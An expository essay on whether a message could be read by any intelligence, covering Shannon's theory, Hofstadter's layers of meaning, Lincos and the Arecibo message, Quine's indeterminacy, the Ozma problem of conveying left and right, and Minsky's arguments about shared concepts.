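# Whether a message can be made readable by any intelligence, and how a common language can be built through feedback

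## What has to be shared before a message can be read

A universally decodable message would be a single fixed message that every reader it might reach understands as its sender meant it. Whether such a message can exist is a question for philosophers of language and computer scientists, but people have asked it most often about interstellar radio signals. The sender of such a signal knows nothing about the reader, shares no language with them, and may wait decades for an answer, if one comes. Scholars face a similar difficulty as readers of undeciphered scripts, and it also arises when a computer is connected to a printer without the right driver. Some writers have tried to design a message so clear that it needs no answer. Others have studied how two parties without a common language can build one, by trying something, checking what happened and correcting themselves.

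The subject is older than radio astronomy. *Towards a Cosmic Language* (Freudenthal, 1980) mentions an article on it that Francis Galton published in 1896. In 1952 the British zoologist Lancelot Hogben proposed a code for communicating between planets, and *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, lists him among those who expected mathematics to make communication possible. Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht, followed in 1960 with Lincos, a language for radio messages that recipients are meant to learn from examples, beginning with arithmetic. Many regard it as the first language designed specifically for extraterrestrials, according to BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*. In 1962 the astronomer Frank Drake tested a picture message in binary digits on nine colleagues, as Heller (2017) recounts in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the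 Power of Social Media*. Archaeologists and linguists took up the subject later. NASA's *Archaeology Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015) has a chapter that compares studying the ancient Greeks and Maya with deciphering alien radio signals. The eighteen chapters that Vakoch and Punske (2024) collected in *Xenolinguistics* range from animal signals to universal grammar, and in one of them Con Slobodchikoff asks why we assume that we can decode alien languages at all.

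### The code that Shannon took for granted

The standard theory of communication starts from a much easier situation. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divides a communication system into five parts. An information source picks a message. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, as a telegraph turns letters into dots and dashes. A channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, carries the signal. A receiver reverses the transmitter's operation to reconstruct the message, and the destination is the person or thing the message is meant for. The code is the rule that links messages to signals. Writers on alien contact usually combine the first two parts as the "sender" and the last two as the "receiver", meaning whoever or whatever reads the message.

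A receiver can recover a message only if it already has the code the transmitter used. Suppose the transmitter applies a code *f* to a message *m* and sends the signal *f*(*m*). A receiver with the same code applies the inverse, *f*⁻¹, and gets *m* back. A receiver with a different code *g* computes *g*⁻¹(*f*(*m*)) instead. The result may be gibberish, or it may be a sensible message other than *m*, which is worse because the reader has no reason to suspect a mistake.

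Shannon also deliberately left meaning out. Shannon wrote that the semantic aspects of communication "are irrelevant to the engineering problem", because an engineer has to build a system that works for whichever message the source picks. The theory therefore measures information by the number of messages the source could have picked. A choice among *N* equally likely messages carries log₂ *N* bits. If a teletype has 32 equally likely symbols, each symbol carries five bits, so "HELP" and "XQZJ" both carry twenty bits. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to the theory, also noted that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information.

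This simplification was right for telephone companies because they owned both ends of the line. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) observe that it depends on the two parties having agreed on a protocol in advance, and they study the case where they have not. Their everyday example is a computer that has to print an image without knowing the printer's format. Even if the cable delivers every bit correctly, the page can come out blank or covered in junk.

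### Frame, outer message and inner message

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter divides a message into three layers that a reader without the code has to work out. Someone walking on a beach finds a sealed bottle with a dry piece of paper inside. Even before seeing any writing, the finder can tell that somebody meant the paper to be read. The frame message is whatever shows a reader that an object or signal is a message. The finder then opens the bottle and sees Japanese characters. Recognising them as Japanese does not require understanding the text, but the finder now knows what kind of reader or dictionary to look for. Clues like this, from which a reader can work out how to decode the text, make up the outer message. The inner message is the content the sender wanted to convey, such as a call for help or a poem.

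The writer of the note cannot help the finder identify its language by adding "This message is in Japanese", written in Japanese, since only someone who reads Japanese could understand it. Hofstadter grants that adding the same sentence in twenty other languages would help in practice, but an English speaker would still have to recognise the English version as English. Similarly, a listener turning the dial of a shortwave radio has to tell speech from static, and then one language from another, before understanding any sentence. Hofstadter therefore describes outer messages as sets of triggers, which work only on a reader who is already disposed to respond to them in the right way. The sender cannot guarantee that disposition from inside the message.

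So something has to be in place at the reader's end. How much depends on how far the sender needs the reader to get.

### Four grades of success

The least a reader can achieve is to recognize that a signal is artificial. Some early proposals aimed only for this, such as the plans described in a CNRS News interview to light fires in trenches, forming signs visible from the Moon or Mars. Recognition seems fairly manageable with radio. In *Testing SETI Message Designs*, Busch and Reddick (2009) expected a distant observer to identify a beacon from Earth by its narrow bandwidth, its frequency modulation and the regular Doppler shifts caused by the Earth's rotation and orbit. The observer would need a radio telescope and some knowledge of astronomy, but no knowledge of anything human.

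A reader who gets further recovers the structure of the message, which is the pattern of relations among its symbols, whatever they stand for. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tests how much of this a reader can do without the code. It uses the message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974, a string of 1,679 binary digits designed to form a picture 23 digits wide and 73 high. Zenil and colleagues arranged the string at different widths and estimated the complexity of each arrangement, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Most widths gave something close to noise, but the estimate dropped sharply at a width of 23, so someone who had never heard of the right layout could pick it out. The method assumes that the original message was orderly and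 that the sender was not trying to mislead.

A reader who recovers the Arecibo picture may still not know what it shows. Knowing that requires reference, the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. The picture includes rough drawings of a DNA molecule, a human being and the telescope. Zenil and colleagues judge that these depend almost completely on human visual conventions, and that their meaning would be essentially impossible to recognise without human context. Using mathematics instead of pictures does not remove the problem. Heller argues that a purely mathematical message might give a reader the syntax of a language but would hardly convey what its symbols mean. When Reddick worked through a coded message that Busch had written, the hardest part was the move from mathematics to physics, where symbols first had to stand for quantities in nature.

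A reader who correctly identifies what a message refers to may still miss what the sender meant. Hofstadter imagines an alien civilisation that finds a recording of a Bach sonata in space and builds a machine to play it. They would hear the right sounds, but if the sender meant to convey what people feel when they hear the piece, the aliens would also need emotions that correspond to human ones, and nobody knows whether such listeners exist elsewhere. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, Freudenthal's mentor, thought the same problem arose between any two people. According to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026), he held that a speaker can at most prompt the listener to form a thought similar to the speaker's own, with no real guarantee that the two match. Heller, who wrote a mock alien message and marked the public's solutions as correct or wrong,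 points out that a real message might have no single correct interpretation.

A claim that any intelligence could read a message is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grade of reading. There is fairly good evidence that readers can find the structure, but this is only weak evidence that they can work out what the message refers to, and almost no evidence that they can tell what the sender meant.

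### What "guaranteed" can mean

The word "guaranteed" is also logically ambiguous. Say that message *m* works for receiver *r*, written *W*(*m*, *r*), if *r* reads *m* as the sender meant it. A guarantee could then promise any of three different things.

- One message for all. There is a message *m* such that, for every receiver *r*, *W*(*m*, *r*). This is what "universally decodable" means.
- A message for each. For every receiver *r* there is some message *m* such that *W*(*m*, *r*). Different receivers may need different messages.
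- One strategy for all. There is a rule for choosing what to send next, in the light of the replies so far, that ends in success with every receiver *r*.

The first two differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every", just as having one key that opens every lock differs from having a key for each lock. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) warns that a society of blind extraterrestrials could not use a visual message, nor a deaf one an auditory message. Suppose these are the two receivers, and the sender can choose between a visual message and an auditory one.

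| | Picture | Sound recording |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf receiver who can see | works | fails |
| Blind receiver who can hear | fails | works |

Each row contains a "works" and each column contains a "fails", so each receiver has a message that works for it, but neither message works for both receivers.

Sending the picture and the recording together would work here, because each receiver could use the part that suits it. Designers of real messages like redundancy for this reason. But sometimes no single message works for both receivers, even though each has a message that would work for it alone. Suppose two receivers each control a door and read strings of 0s and 1s one digit at a time. One reads 1 as "open" and 0 as "shut", and the other does the reverse. The sender wants both doors open at the end. The message "1" works for the first receiver and "0" for the second, but every string ends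 in either 0 or 1, so its last digit leaves one of the doors shut.

A sender that can see the door can transmit 1, check whether the door has opened, and transmit 0 if it hasn't. This rule succeeds with either receiver in at most two attempts, even though the sender doesn't know at the start which receiver is at the other end. With *n* candidate messages, the same procedure takes at most *n* attempts. It eventually succeeds even with an endless list, though nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Goldreich and colleagues use the term "universal strategy" for a rule that works whenever some other rule would have worked, and describe their own version of it as "try and check".

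Replies have this effect only if the sender can tell success from failure and a failed attempt doesn't spoil later ones. If a wrong first digit locked the door permanently, there would still be a message that worked for each receiver, but no strategy that worked for both. The sender of a one-way message gets no reply, so they can't meet even the first condition and have to hope that one message works for every receiver.

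### Who the receivers are

All three promises contain the phrase "every receiver", so the answer depends on who that includes. The receiver class is the set of possible readers for which a message or strategy is supposed to work. A message that works for a whole class also works for every smaller class inside it, so anyone can rescue a failed claim of universality by quietly excluding the readers for whom the message doesn't work. Writers on the subject have had at least four classes in mind.

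No message can be made readable by "any receiver" if the phrase is taken literally, because it would then include every physical system. In Hofstadter's example, a meteorite hits the drifting Bach record, punches a hole in it and continues in its orbit. The meteorite has interacted with the record without decoding anything, and no improvement to the record would change that.

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expects conversation with alien problem solvers to be possible, because every problem solver faces limits of space, time and materials and will tend to find similar ways of coping with them. He excludes stones and storms because they do not seem to solve the kinds of problems we think require intelligence. He calls his own arguments "very weak". He also limits his claim to aliens that want to cooperate and have not developed so far beyond us that their concerns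 have become unintelligible, so the claim covers a good deal less than "any problem solver".

Busch and Reddick set a narrower and more practical condition, which is that the reader can build a radio telescope. They assume that such a reader has the necessary physics and mathematics and knows something about stars. The question can therefore be partly tested by experiment, and they drew a tentatively favourable conclusion from their own, although only humans were available to take part.

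Freudenthal assumed the most, taking his readers to be "akin to humanity" in their mental faculties, though not necessarily in bodily form. Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (1992), lists what Lincos requires of its readers. They need radio equipment that can measure the length and frequency of signals, an intuitive grasp of counting something like ours, and a language of their own in which context and implication work essentially as they do in human languages. They also have to interpret a pause as a separator and a longer pause as a stronger one. Shells and Pebbles describes the project as the reverse of a classroom, where a teacher uses a shared language to teach mathematics. Freudenthal assumes the mathematics is shared and uses it to teach the language.

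These classes are not neatly nested. People in Bach's day had humanlike minds by definition but could not have built a radio telescope. Hofstadter thinks they would very likely have failed to decipher the record if it had landed among them. A favourable result for one class may therefore be weak evidence about another.

The claim that any intelligent reader can read a message is trivially true if "intelligent" means "gets the same meaning out of the symbols as we do", because anyone who cannot read it does not count as intelligent. Hofstadter saw that this definition would make his own case for universal meaning circular, so he asked for a description of intelligence that does not mention reading our messages. Minsky's appeal to problem solving is an attempt to supply one.

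## Two arguments that no message can explain itself

There are two general arguments against a universally decodable message. The first is that a reader needs a key to read a message, and if the key comes inside the message, the reader needs another key to read the first one, which leads to a regress. The second is that however much a sender puts into a message, some reader could interpret all of it consistently in a way the sender did not intend. Neither argument depends on a theory of what aliens are like, and each proves something, though less than it first seems to.

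### The regress of keys

Hofstadter sets out the regress in "The Location of Meaning", the chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that also introduces the frame, outer and inner messages.

1. A reader cannot understand a message without decoding it.
2. To decode it, the reader needs instructions.
3. Instructions are themselves a message.
4. So the reader needs further instructions to decode the instructions, and others to decode those, without end.

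Attaching a dictionary to the message doesn't solve this, because the definitions are made of words that the reader would also have to know. Replacing the definitions with pictures helps only a reader who assumes that the word beside a picture names the thing shown, rather than, say, the artist.

Hofstadter compares the regress to a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise grants Achilles two premises, A and B, from which Z plainly follows, but asks for a rule that Z follows from A and B. Achilles writes the rule down as a third premise. The tortoise grants that too, then asks for a rule that Z follows from all three, and so on, so Achilles never reaches Z. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever use a rule or understand a message.

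People do both all day, so the argument proves too much. One response is to settle for a weaker conclusion, which Hofstadter calls the "jukebox" theory of meaning. When someone presses A and 5 on a jukebox, the buttons only trigger a song that was already in the machine. On this theory, every message likewise only triggers a meaning that the reader supplies. A gramophone record seems to contain its music, because each stretch of groove matches a stretch of sound, and the same player gives different music for a different record. A defender of the jukebox theory can reply that the listener still has to supply whatever turns the sounds into music.

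### Hofstadter's reply

Hofstadter rejects the theory, starting by denying step 2. A reader has to be able to decode a message, but that ability need not come from instructions. Brains are physical objects that follow the laws of physics without instructions, and at some level a brain simply responds to incoming data as a message. Hofstadter thinks people are born with a small amount of "hardware" for this, enough for a child to start learning a language. Each thing the child learns then helps with the next.

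This stops the regress, but it does so inside the reader, which the sender cannot control. The modest conclusion that no message can state the whole of its own key therefore still holds, and Hofstadter accepts it. He regards an explicit language for outer messages as "a contradiction in terms" and thinks the burden of understanding them always falls on the listener.

Hofstadter disputes the further claim that messages have no meaning of their own. If every jukebox played a different song for A-5, the song would belong to the machine. Human brains, however, respond to the same trigger in much the same way, which is why a baby can learn any language. If intelligence is a natural phenomenon that arises in many places and responds alike everywhere, some triggers would have "universal triggering power", and he sees no harm in locating the meaning in the message. He compares this with mass. An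 object's weight changes from planet to planet but its mass does not, so physicists treat mass as a property of the object itself. On his account, an object carries its own meaning to the extent that intelligent beings respond to it predictably.

The reply rests on that "suppose". It only raises the possibility that the reader was born with the key, so the sender doesn't need to provide one. Whether that is so is a factual question about other minds, and Minsky's argument about problem solvers is one attempt to answer it. Dunér, a Swedish historian of ideas, is more cautious. He traces the hope of being understood by other people to cognitive abilities that humans share because they evolved together on Earth, and asks how beings that evolved separately in different environments could communicate.

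Hofstadter's main evidence that minds respond predictably comes from scholars who decipher ancient scripts. He feels that if one team had failed to read a text, another would eventually have succeeded with the same result, so the meaning must have been in the text. But every team was human and was reading what other humans had written, and they often had help. Champollion could make progress with Egyptian hieroglyphs because the Rosetta stone repeats its decree in Greek, which scholars already knew. Michael Ventris deciphered the Linear B tablets in 1952 without a parallel text, but their language turned out to be an early form of Greek. These successes are therefore weak evidence about how the minds of any other species would respond.

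### Plaques, records and DNA

Hofstadter also applies his idea to several objects that an alien civilisation might find drifting in space. The simplest is a metal plaque with two dots on it, one above the other. Its shape may suggest that somebody made it, but two dots are too few to convey anything. A second plaque has nine rows of dots, with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots in them. A reader who counts them can see that each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it, and can continue the series, which mathematicians call the Fibonacci numbers. The sender can then write just 1, 3, and the reader can produce 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18 and so on by the same rule. Because the reader can learn from the long plaque how to read short ones, it carries an outer message as well as an inner one. Hofstadter concludes that sheer length makes an outer message clearer.

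Even nine rows, though, fit more than one rule. Another rule raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power (*n* − 2)/2, where *n* is the row number, and rounds up to a whole number. The first nine results are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34, exactly as on the plaque. Both rules give 55 for the tenth row, but for the eleventh the Fibonacci rule gives 89 and the other gives 91. Almost anyone would pick the Fibonacci rule because it is simpler, but that preference comes from the reader, and what counts as simple may depend on who is reading. Even a reader who picks correctly has learned only a pattern, because nothing on the plaque refers to anything outside it.

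Hofstadter then compares a record of the Bach sonata with one of John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, in which twenty-four performers turn the knobs of twelve radios in ways that Cage left to chance procedures. An alien who found the Cage record could tell from its shape that it was meant to carry something, but would find hardly any pattern to work on. Much of what the piece means to human listeners depends on the musical tradition Cage was rebelling against, so the sender would have to transmit that tradition too. The Bach sonata needs less explanation because it has patterns at many levels that an alien could work from.

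Hofstadter does not claim that Bach's music can be understood without any context. Composers fit melody, harmony and rhythm to the complexity that human listeners can take in, and another species may have quite different limits. Zenil and colleagues warn that outsiders may find it impossible to decode signals that a civilisation sends for its own purposes and not to establish common ground. The warning applies to Bach, who wrote for people in eighteenth-century Germany. A record of his music is probably easier to read than one of Cage's, but it could still be too hard for another species.

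DNA is the most relevant example for radio. A DNA molecule alone in a vacuum produces nothing. To make an organism it needs the chemical machinery of a cell, and much of what that machinery does is not written in the DNA. But Hofstadter imagines a civilisation that intercepts the molecule, works out from its structure what surroundings it needs, and supplies them, getting closer with each attempt. Given many millions of years, they might produce the organism. If they received the same sequence as a string of abstract letters, he thinks they would have virtually no chance.

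The letters and the molecule contain the same sequence, but the molecule also brings part of its context with it, in the form of physical behaviour that the reader can test. Chemistry is the same in an alien laboratory as on Earth, so an alien chemist can put the molecule in different solutions and see what it does. The letters can't be tested this way. A description sent by radio also lacks this behaviour, but Hofstadter thought that technology ruled out sending solid objects to other star systems.

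### The failures nobody would notice

Hofstadter worries that the definition of intelligence may be circular, and this is also the most awkward doubt about his reply. He calls the habit of counting only humanlike readers as intelligent "Earth chauvinism". It is like defining weight as the force an object exerts on the Earth's surface, which makes weight a fixed property of the object only by ignoring every other planet. There could be beings whose messages humans would never recognise as messages, and who would never recognise human ones. Hofstadter asks how anyone could find out that they existed.

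This question also weakens the evidence he hoped for. He thought that contact with another civilisation would support the view that human intelligence is an example of a basic form that recurs in nature, as stars and uranium nuclei do. Contact would support this view only a little, because people can only make contact with civilisations whose signals they recognise as signals. Even after a hundred successful contacts, any number of others could have failed without anyone noticing.

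### Readers with two meanings swapped

The argument from rival readings needs no regress, and its core is a short proof. Let *r*(*m*) be the meaning that a reader *r* gets from a message *m*. Let *a* and *b* be two different meanings, and let *s* be the function that swaps *a* and *b* and leaves every other meaning unchanged. Let *r*′ be a second reader, who reads exactly as *r* does and then applies *s*, so that *r*′(*m*) = *s*(*r*(*m*)). Suppose the sender wants to convey *a*.

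- If *r* reads the message correctly, then *r*(*m*) = *a*. In that case *r*′(*m*) = *s*(*a*) = *b*, which is wrong.
- If *r*′ reads the message correctly, then *s*(*r*(*m*)) = *a*. In that case *r*(*m*) = *b*, which is also wrong.

So if a receiver class contains both readers, no single message conveys *a* to the whole class. This holds however long or cleverly designed the message is, because *m* stands for the entire transmission, including any dictionary, worked examples or repetitions. The two doors whose controllers read 0 and 1 in opposite ways are a small example of this.

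The proof allows both readers to understand a message with some third meaning, because the swap does not affect that meaning. In a larger class, the fraction of readers who understand can be much smaller. Suppose there are *n* possible meanings and the class contains a reader for every way of rearranging them. Then whatever the sender transmits, only one reader in *n* takes it to mean *a*. If the sender needs to convey all *n* meanings, each with its own symbol, at most one reader in *n*! gets them all right, which for ten meanings is one in 3,628,800.

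The mathematics is correct, so any dispute must be about whether *r*′ belongs in a class of intelligent readers. Sometimes it clearly does. In most of Europe people nod for yes and shake their heads for no, while Bulgarians traditionally do the reverse, and neither habit shows a lack of intelligence.

But a Bulgarian who spent a week in Paris would notice the difference and adjust, whereas *r*′ never adjusts. Suppose a message shows one symbol beside two dots and another beside three dots, a thousand times. *r* concludes that the first symbol means "two". *r*′ must reach the same conclusion and then, for no reason, think of three. One could reasonably say that *r*′ isn't intelligent, as Hofstadter in effect does when he supposes that all intelligences respond alike. A class that contains a swapped reader for every pair of meanings includes a great many readers who disregard whatever evidence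 the sender gives them. The proof rules out a message that works for such a class, but not one that works for every reader who responds sensibly to evidence.

This defence fails where no evidence in the message could favour one reading over the other. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) gives an example. Alice and Bob speak different languages, and an interpreter who knows both could write each of them rules for translating. Suppose they end up with those rules, but with "left" and "right" swapped, "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise" swapped, and so on for every word that depends on them. Without being perverse or ignoring anything, Alice and Bob can then talk for as long as they like and each find the conversation perfectly sensible.

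The example also shows that feedback may not expose a misreading, even when Alice and Bob can exchange as many questions and answers as they want. A reply helps only if it would have been different had the reading been wrong. Juba and Sudan respond by weakening the standard for success. They are willing to count an exchange as a success if the parties could not distinguish it from one, as long as it achieves something. They add this condition because Bob cannot distinguish between different Alices who say nothing, and they don't want to count silence as success. Their later theory therefore starts from what Bob hopes to get out of the conversation, and it deliberately allows for partners whose language is a translation of another partner's.

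### Which relabellings go unnoticed

A reader can swap "left" and "right" without noticing because both words relate to the rest of the language in the same way. Most pairs of words can't be swapped like this. If a reader swaps "two" and "three" and changes nothing else, they will read "2 + 2 = 4" as "3 + 3 = 4" and can tell that something is wrong.

However, the reader could keep the swap by also reinterpreting the plus sign as an operation that exchanges any twos and threes, adds, and then exchanges them again in the answer. Every true sum in the message is still true under this reading.

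| Message | Ordinary reader | Relabelled reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | adding one and one gives two | the odd operation on one and one gives three |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | adding two and two gives four | the odd operation on three and three gives four |
| 3 + 1 = 4 | adding three and one gives four | the odd operation on two and one gives four |

The trick works however we shuffle the things a message is about. As long as we shuffle the relations between them to match, every true sentence stays true. A message that consists only of symbols and their pattern therefore fixes its content only up to a relabelling of those things. This is why recovering the structure of a message is so much easier than recovering what it refers to. Zenil and colleagues report that researchers have made little progress on meaning beyond very basic statistical patterns.

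Far fewer relabellings are possible if the reader already knows which relation each symbol stands for. Once a reader knows which symbol means "the next number" and where counting starts, no counting number can change places with another. Some parts of mathematics leave a choice open even then. For example, −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*. If the two are exchanged everywhere, every true equation that uses only addition, multiplication, whole numbers and *i* remains true. A sender could teach a distant reader the whole algebra of complex numbers, and they would still have no way to establish that they both used *i* for the same root. This doesn't matter in algebra, but a similar confusion between left and right can matter a good deal to someone following instructions for a machine.

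### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that the problem remains when the speakers are human and standing next to each other. A linguist arrives among people whose language is unrelated to any other. A rabbit runs past, a local says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist can test this by saying "gavagai" on other occasions and seeing whether the local agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" could mean any of these, and the local would agree and disagree on the same occasions whichever it meant.

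The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after translating "is the same as". Someone who prefers the translation "undetached rabbit part" can take the local expression to mean "belongs with", and the answers fit again. The same manoeuvre saved the reader who confused two and three. Quine concluded that two people could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet conflict with each other. In his view, no further fact could make either one the correct manual.

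Noam Chomsky replied that this situation is normal in science. Physicists also choose between theories that fit the same evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about physics. Quine answered that the problem is worse for translation, because even knowing every physical fact would not settle the choice between manuals. That answer will persuade only people who already think that only physical facts, or facts about behaviour, could settle what a word means. John Searle argued instead that people know in their own case that they mean rabbits and not rabbit parts, so a theory on which there is no difference must have left something out.

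Gareth Evans looked instead at how the word combines with others. Suppose the locals deny "white gavagai" when a brown rabbit with a white foot goes by. A white part of a rabbit is present, so if "gavagai" means "rabbit part", they ought to agree. A defender of Quine can keep the rival translation by taking "white" to mean "part of a white rabbit", but each such change makes the dictionary stranger, and Evans thought the changes explained nothing about why people speak as they do. David Lewis argued that some candidates are better suited to be meanings because they correspond to real divisions in nature, and that rabbits are therefore a better candidate than rabbit stages.

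In practice, linguists and children both settle on "rabbit" easily. Psychologists such as Ellen Markman have found that young children tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object, and adults seem to do the same. This human habit explains how people understand each other, but a sender cannot assume that aliens share it. Lewis's natural divisions would be more useful because they would be the same for everyone, provided that other minds divide the world along them. When Searle sends a signal, the receiver does not get his knowledge of what he means by it.

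The reader of a one-way message is also much worse off than Quine's linguist, who can see the rabbit and get yes-or-no answers from a speaker. So Quine's puzzle could be a serious problem for interstellar radio even if it isn't one for human translators.

### The Ozma problem

Physicists can say exactly what symbols fail to convey about left and right, and what it takes to convey it. Martin Gardner posed the problem in *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964) and named it after Project Ozma, Drake's 1960 search for alien radio signals. *The Ozma Problem* (2020) supposes that humans are in radio contact with life on another planet and want to explain which side they call left. The humans may not send images, but they may ask the aliens to carry out any experiment.

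The Arecibo message shows why a picture in binary digits would not help. The digits arrive one after another, with no left or right, and the reader has to lay them out in rows. Filling each row from left to right gives the picture the sender drew, and filling each row from right to left gives its mirror image. The relations among the dots are the same in both.

Experiments with magnets can't tell the aliens which side humans call left. If a current flows northwards through a wire above a compass, the north end of the needle swings to the west, but the aliens have to know which end humans call north. On Earth, it is the end that points towards the Arctic. Without the Earth, one would have to describe how to magnetise a needle with a coil and specify whether the current goes round the coil clockwise, and the aliens don't know which direction is clockwise. Currents, polarised light and gyroscopes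 fail for a similar reason. Gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear force do not distinguish left from right (Paschos, 2020, *How to Tell Matter From Antimatter*). If an experiment governed by those forces can happen, so can its mirror image, and a description that avoids the words "left" and "right" fits both.

Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* considers using DNA to explain left and right, since its double helix normally twists like a right-handed screw. This would work for a friend on Earth who could purify some DNA and examine it. Aliens may have no DNA, and if they made some from a description, they would need to know which of two mirror-image forms to make.

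Until 1957 there was no known solution. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* suggests that if Richard Feynman had given his lecture on the problem ten years earlier, he might have had to admit that no known law of physics would solve it. That changed with an experiment by Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues, following a proposal by the physicists T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang. They cooled radioactive cobalt-60 almost to absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. Each nucleus emits an electron when it decays. If left and right were physically equivalent, equal numbers of electrons would have come out along the field and against it, but more came out against it. In April 1957, Scientific American's *The Overthrow of Parity* reported that experiments had revealed an absolute distinction between right and left.

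Ask Mathematician's *If you are talking to a distant alien* (2012) explains how the decay can define "clockwise", because the direction of the radiation shows which way the current runs round the coil. A sender could transmit instructions based on this.

1. Wind a wire into a coil, put very cold cobalt-60 in the middle and pass a current through the wire.
2. Count the electrons that the cobalt emits towards each end, and find the end where more of them come out.
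3. Look into the coil from that end. The direction in which electrons travel round the wire is "anticlockwise".
4. At the top of the coil, the electrons in the wire are moving towards the side called "left".

The instructions never use "left" or "clockwise" before defining them. Both parties follow the same procedure and get the same result because the weak force, which governs this kind of decay, acts the same way for both. Symbols alone could not have conveyed which direction is left, because any description that fits the world also fits its mirror image unless it mentions something that the mirror would change.

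Ask a Mathematician points out that the method fails if the aliens and their planet are made of antimatter, because the experiment then comes out reversed. Both sides would see the expected result and wrongly believe they had agreed. Feynman therefore advised being wary of an alien who holds out its left hand to shake, since it may be made of antimatter.

A further experiment can show whether the aliens are made of matter or antimatter. The weak force also treats the two slightly differently, as Paschos notes. For example, a particle called the long-lived neutral kaon decays into a positron a little more often than into an electron. The sender can ask the aliens whether the more common product has the same charge as the light particles in their own atoms or the opposite charge. For humans, it has the opposite charge. Aliens who give the other answer are made of antimatter, and the sender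 can reverse the instructions for them.

The task is easier if the rules allow the signal itself to serve as a sample. A radio wave's electric field can rotate as the wave travels, and a suitable antenna can detect which way it turns. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge Part III* observes that an antimatter alien would take the field to point in the opposite direction but would find it rotating the same way, so the antenna works for either kind of alien. This method has the same advantage that the DNA molecule had over the letters, because the sender transmits something with a direction of rotation instead of a description of one.

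Experiments can't resolve every ambiguity. They can settle which direction a message means by "left", because the world is not symmetric between left and right and a reader with the right equipment can detect the difference. But no measurement can show whether an alien word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. This ambiguity is harmless for many purposes, since someone who asks for a rabbit and gets all its undetached parts has received a rabbit.

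In the 1970s the Soviet radio astronomer B. N. Panovkin concluded that civilisations with different systems of concepts could not make contact through communication channels at all. He had earlier written a chapter on how the space medium affects radio signals for Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, a 1969 collection in which B. V. Sukhotin also described methods for deciphering a message in unknown symbols and an unknown language. The Ozma problem suggests that Panovkin's conclusion is too strong, since two parties who never meet can agree on left and right by each doing the same experiment. But they can do the same experiment only if the reader already knows what the sender means by "cobalt", "coil" and "electron", and the sender cannot point to a piece of cobalt by radio to explain the word.

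## Whether all intelligences must share some ideas

A reader who doesn't know the sender's word for cobalt may still have the idea of cobalt, or at least of number, and then only has to find out which symbol stands for it. How much this helps depends on which ideas the sender and reader must share. Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made the strongest argument that such ideas exist, starting from what any mind needs to solve problems.

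### Economics and sparseness

Minsky's economics principle is that a mind's power depends on how well it manages limited resources. An animal with limited space and materials does better if it can divide the world into things, and one with limited time does better if it can represent its goals and choose between them. He therefore expects every intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and a way to remember procedures that worked.

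This shows at most that every mind will have some way of doing these jobs, and there might be many ways. Minsky narrows the possibilities with his sparseness principle, which is that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, "those things will tend to be identical". He argues that for some jobs, one idea is far simpler than any other that would work. Evolution tends to try simple things first, so it will find that idea long before the alternatives.

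Minsky's evidence comes from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Because the tables are finite, the machines can be listed in order, starting with those that have the fewest rules. Minsky and Bobrow looked at the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer. Minsky called them A-machines, for arithmetic. He concluded that any machine that counts in a really different way must be so much more complicated that a brain would find many A-machines first.

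The result is good evidence that counting is easy to discover by chance. It is weaker evidence that every intelligence would recognise arithmetic in a message, because a machine that lengthens a string has no concept of number and doesn't add or multiply. The order of the list also depends on Turing's way of writing rules, and evolution doesn't work through lists of Turing machines.

### Trying to change arithmetic

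Minsky also invites the reader to invent a different arithmetic, one with no number 4. Then 2 + 2 needs a new answer. If that answer is 5, then 5 is now even, and so are 7 and 9, and 5 + 5 needs a new answer too. Once you have repaired everything, you have ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed, where "5" means four.

Making two different numbers equal disrupts arithmetic more. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must be zero. So 9 equals 3, and 4 + 5 = 3. Mathematicians use number systems that cycle like this, but this one wouldn't work for counting sheep, because it can't distinguish six sheep from none.

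Numbers can have three signs instead of two, although Minsky, who spent days looking for such numbers as a schoolboy, later concluded that they don't exist. The three signs can be directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that one step in each brings you back to zero, and you multiply signs by adding their angles. The result is the Eisenstein integers, a known part of the complex numbers. This exception somewhat supports Minsky's case, because an attempt to invent a new arithmetic has again led to one that was already known.

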